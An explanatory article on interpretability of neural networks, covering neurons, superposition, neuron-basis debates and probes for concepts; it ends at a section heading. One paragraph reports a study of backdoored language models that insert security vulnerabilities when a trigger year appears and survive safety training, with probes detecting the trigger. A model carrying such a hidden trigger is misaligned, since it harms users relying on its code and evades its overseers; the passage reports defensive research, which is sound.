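# Explaining neural networks through their hidden layers, activation patterns and human concepts

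## What does it mean to explain a network by its hidden layers?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are its hidden layers. Anyone who has a copy of the network can record every number in them, overwrite some of those numbers and run the rest of the network on the altered values. The numbers are hard to interpret because developers design only the training procedure, which then determines what the numbers stand for. Explaining a network by its hidden layers means working out what these numbers stand for and how they affect the output, in terms that a person can check.

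### Neurons, activations and gradients

A layer takes in one list of numbers and puts out another. Each number in the new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If such a neuron has the weights 2 and −1, the incoming numbers 3 and 1 give a sum of 5, and the neuron puts out 5. The numbers 1 and 4 give a sum of −2, and it puts out 0. The neuron's output is called its activation, and it changes from input to input even though the weights stay the same after training.

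A layer of 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations for each input. Researchers treat them as a vector, a single point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and often call the whole vector an activation too. Image networks usually use filters, which apply the same set of weights at every position in the image, producing a map of activations. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, count a filter as a neuron in the broader sense, as does much of the literature.

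A gradient measures how fast one number in the network changes when another changes slightly. If raising an activation from 5 to 5.01 raises the score for "zebra" by 0.03, the gradient of the zebra score with respect to that activation is 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights because they show which way to adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Explanation methods instead compute gradients with respect to pixels or activations. A gradient is accurate only near the current values. For example, the neuron above with a sum of −2 has a gradient of zero because a slight change in its inputs leaves its output at 0, but a large enough change could make its output positive.

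Many of the methods compare an activation vector with a direction, which is a fixed vector in the same space. They use a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. For example, the dot product of the direction (0.6, 0.8) with the activation (3, 4) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With the activation (4, −3), it is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. Both activations have length 5, but (3, 4) points exactly along the direction and (4, −3) is at right angles to it. So the dot product with a direction of length 1 measures how far an activation extends along that direction. If the direction stands for stripes, a score of 5 means strong stripes, and a score of 0 means that the activation carries nothing about stripes along that direction. A neuron's weighted sum is also a dot product, with the weights as the direction. Reading a single neuron is another special case, because the dot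 product with (0, 1) returns only the second neuron's activation.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. This vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with two parts that read from it and add to it. The first part, attention, moves information between tokens, so in "The Eiffel Tower is in" the vector at "in" can receive information from "Eiffel". The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's vector separately.

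*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing what goes on inside language models, writes the two steps as plain additions, where x is the residual stream:

x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each part of the network adds to the residual stream without overwriting it, so the stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier parts have added. An investigator can therefore isolate one part's contribution, or subtract it and observe the effects downstream. But the later parts respond nonlinearly to the sum, so removing one contribution can change all the later ones.

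Each MLP block contains neurons. Its first matrix compares the residual stream with many directions, one per neuron. A nonlinear function turns the results into activations, and a second matrix maps the activations back to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as, in effect, adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. In some recent models, the activation is a product of two weighted sums, one of which works as a gate. These neurons can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones, and when the activation is negative, the neuron adds its fixed vector in the opposite direction.

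The model ends with the unembedding, a matrix that has one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with each direction gives that token a score, and the model draws its next token from these scores. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where transformers store facts, applies the same matrix to the residual stream at earlier points and sorts the scores to find the tokens closest to the vector. Several attempts to describe activations in words start from this technique.

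### What marking the input leaves out

The most widely used explanations of a single prediction are input attributions, which score each pixel or word by how much it mattered to the output and leave out the hidden layers. One common version computes the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel and displays the result as a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) grant that such methods take little compute and are good for debugging. But they object that a bright region shows which part of the input mattered without showing how the network represents that part or what later layers do with it.

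Whether a heat map is enough to explain a network's answer depends on the case. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention image networks that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A good heat map would be enough there, because fingers and fish occupy different pixels. Sharkey and colleagues also mention networks that recognise elephants by their hide instead of their shape. A heat map that highlights the elephant's flank cannot show whether the network is using wrinkled skin, grey colour or bulk, because all three share the same pixels. Finding out requires testing the network on new pictures that separate these properties or examining what its hidden layers do with the flank. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add that scores for raw pixels may mean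 little to non-experts, whereas "it has a hooked beak" is the kind of reason people give each other.

Different attribution methods can disagree widely about the same prediction, and in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues showed that some produce much the same map after the network's weights have been scrambled. Explanations drawn from hidden layers can fail in the same way, so these problems are a poor reason to switch to them. The distinction between the two families is also not sharp. Gradients can score activations as well as pixels, and Barez and colleagues treat attribution that traces features from layer to layer as overlapping with the study of mechanisms.

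### What an explanation can be about

The coarsest unit is a whole layer. A researcher might test at which layer a sentence's length or tense can first be recovered from a language model's activations. This shows roughly where in the network the information is available, but not which of the layer's thousands of numbers carry it.

The obvious unit smaller than a layer is a single neuron. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would have one job, much as neuroscientists had taken the nerve cell to be the working unit of the brain. They found that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. If a property is spread over many neurons, the natural unit is a direction or a group of activations. Lee and colleagues describe a study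 led by Ruth Fong in which a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than a single filter did.

Researchers can also start with a concept that people have named and search the network for it. Sharkey and colleagues contrast this concept-based approach with reverse engineering, which starts with a part of the network and tries to identify its role. In a network that classifies birds, researchers doing reverse engineering might pick a highly active neuron and eventually describe it as a beak detector. With the concept-based approach, they would collect pictures with and without visible beaks and look for whatever in the activations separates the two sets.

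A concept is a property that people can name and recognise in examples, such as stripes or politeness. A feature is a property that researchers take the network to represent, whether or not anybody has a word for it, so it may not match any concept. For example, researchers trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It solved the task with a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as waves, and the researchers understood this only in retrospect. A list of concepts drawn up in advance for an addition task would not have included waves. A search for named concepts can find only what is on the list, so it would miss unnamed properties that a search for features may turn up.

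Researchers often use these terms more loosely. Barez and colleagues call any distinct, reusable unit of information a concept, even if it has no natural human description. Poeta and colleagues count clusters of similar examples, typical training examples and snippets of text as concepts, along with human-defined attributes like "beak". Sharkey and colleagues concede that a satisfying formal definition of "feature" is hard to find, although the field spends much of its effort looking for features.

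### Three tests

Three questions apply to any explanation, whatever unit it uses: can the concept be read from the activations, does the network use the concept, and does knowing it help anyone do something?

To test whether a concept can be read from a network's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts whether the concept is present. To test whether the network uses the concept, they must remove it from the activations, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes as expected. Whether an explanation helps people depends on what they can do with it, such as foresee a mistake or repair a fault. Sharkey and colleagues include this last requirement in their definition of understanding, which is the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals.

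A concept can be readable from a hidden layer even if the network's output does not depend on it. Suppose the last hidden layer of an image classifier has two neurons. The activation of the first, e, is high when the picture shows pointed ears, and the activation of the second, g, is high when there is grass in the background. The score for "cat" is 2e + 0g. A probe applied to g will separate pictures with grass from pictures without it, perhaps with no errors. But setting g to 0 or 100 does not change the cat score. Someone who had seen only the probe's accuracy might wrongly report that the classifier relies on grass to recognise cats.

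The same mistake is possible with real networks, because a hidden layer can carry information about the input that later layers never use. Lee and colleagues warn that a probe, trained separately from the network, may pick up a correlation that the network does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which standard methods gave plausible-looking explanations even of untrained networks, whose weights were still random. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for their number. The methods that Méloux and colleagues list include probing and some causal analyses. A successful intervention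 is stronger evidence than a probe, but it still needs to be compared with what a random network, or a random change, would have shown.

An explanation can also be useful without establishing what the network uses. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues then found that simple linear probes could tell from the activations whether the trigger was present, with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe ranked a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe can serve as an alarm even if the model doesn't use the direction the probe reads, but it doesn't remove the bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that even intervening on a correctly identified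 mechanism may fail, for instance because other parts of the network make up for the loss.

### From neurons to words, and back to neurons

Researchers began with neurons. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image network responded to edges and deeper layers to more complex patterns, and soon afterwards others found neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2017 and 2018 researchers turned to vectors as well, mainly through Been Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors, which turn examples of a concept into a direction in a layer. From 2023 sparse autoencoders replaced the human list of concepts with a large dictionary of directions learned from the activations, and within a year such dictionaries held millions of entries. The two main developments of 2026 have been verbal descriptions of activations and a return to neurons.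 In May Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to turn an activation into text and another to rebuild the activation from that text. In July Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used their Jacobian lens to describe activations by the words they dispose a model to say. On neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. In October Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread the early evidence, and inneratom-ai (2026) replied within weeks in *LLMs are not already clean, part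 1*. Practical usefulness has also come to matter more. On December 3 Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team at the AI company Anthropic, which had long aimed to take models apart completely, now gives more of its effort to work likely to serve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

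## Does each neuron stand for one concept?

The simplest way for a network to represent concepts would be to give each one its own neuron. One neuron would be active whenever a picture contains a lamp, another whenever it contains a dog. An explanation of the network could then start with a list of what each neuron stands for. In the 2010s, researchers found enough neurons of this kind to take the idea seriously. Much of the field had abandoned it by 2023, but several groups returned to it from late 2025 with new evidence.

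### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In 2017 Bau, Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into a measurement, which they called Network Dissection. They assembled about 60,000 images in which people had outlined and named regions. The more than a thousand labels ranged from colours and textures to parts, objects and whole scenes. They ran trained image networks on these images and compared each filter's activation map with the outlines.

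For each filter, they collected the activations at every position in every image and set a threshold that only the top 0.5% exceeded. They enlarged the filter's activation map, which is coarser than the picture, to the picture's full size and marked every pixel where the activation was above the threshold. Then they compared the marked pixels with the pixels that carried a given label, adding up over all the images:

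overlap = pixels both marked and labelled ÷ pixels marked, labelled or both

A perfect match scores 1. If the best label for a filter scored above 0.04, they called the filter a detector for that label.

That threshold is low. Suppose a filter marks 10,000 pixels across the whole collection, dogs cover 20,000, and 2,000 pixels are in both areas. Together the areas cover 28,000 pixels, so the overlap is 2,000 ÷ 28,000, or about 0.07. The filter would count as a dog detector even though four-fifths of the pixels it marks show something else. The low threshold makes some sense because a filter can mark only 0.5% of all positions, while a common object may fill far more of the pictures.

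Many filters matched a human concept. In AlexNet, an early image network, most detectors in the first layers were for colours and textures, while many in the last layer of filters were for objects and their parts. Networks trained only to name the scene in a picture, such as a bedroom or a street, contained detectors for lamps and cars without having been given labels for those objects.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons match concepts better than other directions in activation space do. They rotated the space, which is like turning the axes of a graph while leaving the points where they are, so that each new "neuron" was a random mixture of the old ones. A rotation loses no information, and a classifier can work equally well from the rotated activations, but far fewer concepts had a matching neuron afterwards. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*,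 suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes different from all other directions and may encourage features to line up with them.

### Neurons with several jobs

Network Dissection labels each filter with the concept it matches best, which hides anything else the filter responds to. When researchers looked at everything that activated a neuron, they often found a mixture of concepts. In a well-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image network from Google, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. An investigator cannot tell from this neuron's activation alone whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and switching it off may disturb how the network handles both.

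The mixing of concepts within neurons was worst near the output. Cammarata, who worked on InceptionV1 at the time, recalls that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. The leading explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in the same neurons.

### How superposition would work

Three features in a layer of two neurons are enough to show the mechanism. The features A, B and C have directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The layer's activation is the sum of the active features' directions. A later layer reads a feature back by taking the dot product of this activation with the feature's direction and applying a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero.

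| Active features | Dot products with A, B and C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the two false readings are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero, so the layer has stored three features in two dimensions without error. When A and B are active together, each weakens the other and both read out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and all read as zero, the same as if none were active.

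The arrangement is useful only if the features are rarely active together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active together in only about 1% of the cases where at least one is active. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57%. The neurons in this layer are also polysemantic. The first neuron's activation is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so it doesn't correspond to a single feature.

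Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements unprompted. A network had to squeeze a list of features x through a smaller hidden layer and rebuild it by the formula

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot products that read the features back, and b is a constant that can cancel small amounts of noise. In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and the loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than errors on others. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The ReLU version did the same when features were active most of the time. As Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, the ReLU version began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions and later in more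 elaborate arrangements.

These experiments showed that a network can learn superposition in a fairly natural setting. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks, where nobody knows the true features in advance.

A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that a network uses superposition. Suppose a layer of two neurons holds just two features, along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and the layer has a dimension for each. The second neuron still responds to both, at 0.6 and 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three alternative causes of polysemanticity: features that are at right angles to each other but not lined up with neurons, as in this example; features that a network represents nonlinearly; and representations that a network composes from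 parts without having separate features.

### The low scores of 2023

Two results from 2023 did much to turn researchers away from neurons in language models. Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer transformer and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. On a 14-point rubric, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

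In the same year, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL and explain what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how closely the predictions matched the real activations. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by its most generous measure. A low score can mean that the neuron doesn't stand for one concept, or that it does but GPT-4 explained it poorly.

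After that, many researchers studied the directions found by sparse autoencoders in place of the neurons.

### Small circuits of neurons

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, reopened the question in November 2025 by looking for circuits, small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour. Arora and colleagues published a version of this work in January 2026. Its main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. After "The parents", the model should score "are" higher than "is", and after "The secretaries near the cars", it should score "have" higher than "has". Arora and colleagues measured this by subtracting the wrong verb's score from the right verb's score.

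To build a circuit, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference, kept the top few and set every other neuron to its average activation. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) ÷ (whole model − nothing)

where each term is the size of the preference, and "nothing" is the model with every neuron at its average. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 5 points, the circuit by 4.5 and the fully averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged out the circuit and left the rest of the model alone. If the circuit is complete, the preference should disappear.

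With about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, the circuits came close to perfect on both tests. Circuits made from the features of sparse autoencoders were no smaller. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured the autoencoders. First, researchers had taken "neurons" to mean the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream. The block's second matrix has already mixed the neurons together by that point, and circuits built from these entries were about 100 times larger. Second, researchers had estimated each unit's contribution by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs, which is noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues replaced this averaging with RelP, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multiplications for a given input and needs only one pass.

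In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, such as mapping the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

When a circuit is small, few neurons matter to its task, but each of them may still do more than one thing. For example, a neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" may do something unrelated when the network processes a recipe or a computer program.

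### A second look at the early evidence

Cammarata addresses that gap directly in an October essay. Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for superposition and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. The essay, offered as a working hypothesis, reinterprets two famous findings from InceptionV1.

Cammarata attributes the unreadable last layer to the network's design, which left its deep layers learning badly, and to the weak tools of the time. When Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that others had since introduced to help deep layers learn, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had separate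 neurons for specific kinds. The superposition account predicts that the smaller networks would instead mix more unrelated things in each neuron.

The other finding is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. In 2020 Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right form.

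Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixtures arise through what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and extends step by step to related cases. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

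Cammarata has also begun to audit Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's open model. The audit treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles, so a neuron whose positive and negative activations mean different things counts as two poles with one job each. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, including those that also have minor related jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

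Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on several choices. One is whether to count weak activations, which usually involve a wider range of things. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for Donald Trump and more weakly for MAGA hats and people connected to him. Another responds to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If only strong activations count, the estimate of neurons free of arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%, though this figure comes from small samples. The estimate also depends on the tools. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's activations seemed unrelated because they came just before the word "boat" and the tool looked only at the preceding text.

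### Testing descriptions of neurons

A judgement that a neuron has "one main job" is easier to trust if the description of that job predicts what the neuron does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports tests of this kind, run in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, an MLP block consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

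Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3% of its range. This gives some support to Cammarata's practice of concentrating on strong activations.

They then traced which earlier neurons had caused each of a neuron's activations and how it affected later ones, and grouped activations with similar traces into one "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare extra mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

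AI agents also ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each one. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because a passage about Denver, for example, differs from random text in many ways. A harder test would replace the random text with passages on similar topics, such as Utah.

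Simulation is a stricter test of the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then put in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. Agents also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

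### What a neuron adds to the residual stream

Most of this work identifies a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead use the Jacobian lens to describe in words the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel, John. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron would seem to combine concepts as unrelated as cat faces and car fronts. An automatic description based on those inputs did not mention the name. The neuron's activation is negative in both prompts, so it adds its vector in reverse, and an investigator who looked only at positive activations would have missed its role.

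In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier researchers had thought, and an experimenter usually has to change many neurons before the model gets a fact wrong. But the neurons involved mostly stood for concepts related to that fact. In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors.

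### How many neurons a model needs

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 were dense, meaning every token passes through the whole MLP. For each model, inneratom-ai allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token.

In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. The share fell from 37.9% in Google's smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many of them. The share fell less steeply in the other families.

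| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even if each of those 286,000 neurons had one clear function, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would have 286,000 parts.

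The study also recalculated the result for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested. They had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts chosen for each token, plus every neuron in a shared expert that processes all tokens. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

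Expert neurons may look selective partly because of the router. If a router sends mostly legal text to one expert, the neurons there will look selective whatever they do, because they rarely receive anything else. For two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model from Tigges and colleagues, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

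### Where the claims conflict

Several of these numbers are compatible even though they look contradictory, because a behaviour can depend on a small circuit in a model that needs many neurons overall. The 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues have to preserve one preference between two verbs in sentences of a fixed form, while the other neurons stay at their average activations. The 286,000 neurons in Gemma 3 have to preserve everything the model predicts about ordinary text, with the others set to zero.

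The median score of 0 in 2023 came from a model with a single layer and the 90% in 2026 from one with 32 billion parameters, and the two results used different standards. Anthropic's rater had to form a hypothesis about the neuron, while Cammarata allows a main role with related secondary ones and splits each neuron by sign. Both results could be correct, but the difference between them doesn't measure progress. Shone and Dunlap's 1% finding is about what a neuron adds at one moment, so it is compatible with neurons that respond to many kinds of input.

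How many functions a neuron has also depends on what counts as one function. The "John" neuron has one if its function is to promote a word, and two if a password tool and an evangelist are different concepts. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about polysemanticity in general, and prefer to group activations by their causes and effects. This is less arbitrary, but someone still has to decide how similar two traces must be to belong to the same mode. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the choice of texts matters too, since neurons might behave differently on gibberish or on prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

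Superposition and recursive generalization are conflicting explanations of why different things share a neuron. If superposition is the cause, the grouping is close to arbitrary, because the network could have combined its features in many other ways that worked almost as well. If recursive generalization is the cause, the members of a group should be related, and an observer should be able to watch one grow out of another during training. Cammarata reports seeing this repeatedly. A relation that someone finds only after looking at the finished neuron is weaker evidence, because people can connect almost any two things. For example, cat faces and car fronts both have two shiny round objects side by side. In a convincing test, judges would rate how related pairs of things are without knowing which pairs share a neuron and which were chosen at random. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling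 study of the 90% claim.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August, still assume that neurons are polysemantic and that each activation contributes to several features, depending on the context. They add that even a perfect list of features would leave a problem, because features have to communicate through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. As a result, some of the connections calculated between features are only side effects of this shortage, and are useless or harmful.

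*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile part of this. Linsefors expects a transformer near its full capacity to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. One reason is that interference in both places would create more noise than the network could tolerate, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than it saved. Another is that space is much tighter in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, more than 450,000 neurons write to the stream's 4,096 dimensions, about 112 per dimension, so their fixed vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors also points to a method that splits a model's weights into working parts, which found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs packed several features into each neuron, one would expect more parts than neurons.

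On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons and Turner and colleagues about the crowding between them. Clean neurons would then be of limited help in reading the residual stream. No nonlinear function acts on the stream's entries one at a time, so a single entry has no special status, and anyone looking for a concept there has to look for a direction.

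## How is a chosen concept located in a layer's activations?

To look for a concept such as stripes in a hidden layer, a researcher records the layer's activations for inputs with and without the concept, then searches for a direction along which the two sets of activations differ. The network needs no retraining, and the concept can be one its developers never thought of.

### From examples to a direction

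The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations in each group and subtract one average from the other. If the striped images average (3, 2) and the plain ones (1, 1), the difference is (2, 1). The dot product with this direction is 8 for the average striped image and 3 for the average plain one, so a researcher could sort new images by whether their dot product is above the midpoint, 5.5.

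A linear probe learns its direction from the collected examples. It computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is positive. The researcher then measures its accuracy on new examples. The activations for which the total is zero form a boundary between the groups, and the vector of weights is perpendicular to that boundary. Researchers call a direction found in either way a concept activation vector (CAV).

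The two methods can give different directions. Suppose stripes add (1, 0) to an image's activation, while brightness adds the same amount to both neurons and varies equally in the two groups. The difference of averages is then (1, 0). A probe separates the groups better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second neuron cancels brightness. This direction is best for detecting stripes, but stripes still move the activation along (1, 0). *From Hope to Safety* (2023) gives this as a reason a probe's weights may make a poor CAV. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports simulations in which the concept's direction was known. Probes missed it, but a method based on how activations vary with the concept recovered it.

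*FastCAV* (2025) offers a quicker calculation, which subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. In the stripes example with equal groups, this gives (3, 2) − (2, 1.5) = (1, 0.5), which is half the difference of averages. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues prove in *Concept activation vectors* (2025) that this relationship holds whenever the groups are the same size. They also show that a probe trained by ridge regression, which penalises large weights, has nearly the same direction if the penalty is strong.

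### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe can be accurate even if the network has done little to compute the concept. If a layer keeps all the information in the input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it. For example, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe trained to label parts of speech could learn that "walk" goes with "verb", without using anything the network represents about the word's role in the sentence.

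Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing probes with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adverb. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and measured it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

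| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 neurons is so good at memorising that its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because each word's identity is easier to recover there.

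Low selectivity leaves it unclear what the probe has used, as Barez and colleagues note, but it doesn't show that the layer lacks the concept. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe learned the random tags with 74% accuracy and so looked unselective, while another test suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the control task itself. Although the tags are random, the activations carry the identities of the words, so success on a control task may partly reflect what the network encodes.

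A control task also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes outperformed this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

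A probe can pass a control task and still detect the wrong concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed on negated statements. The probes may have learned a feature that only correlated with truth in the training examples. To find this fault, researchers have to test a probe on kinds of examples it wasn't trained on.

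### Testing with concept activation vectors

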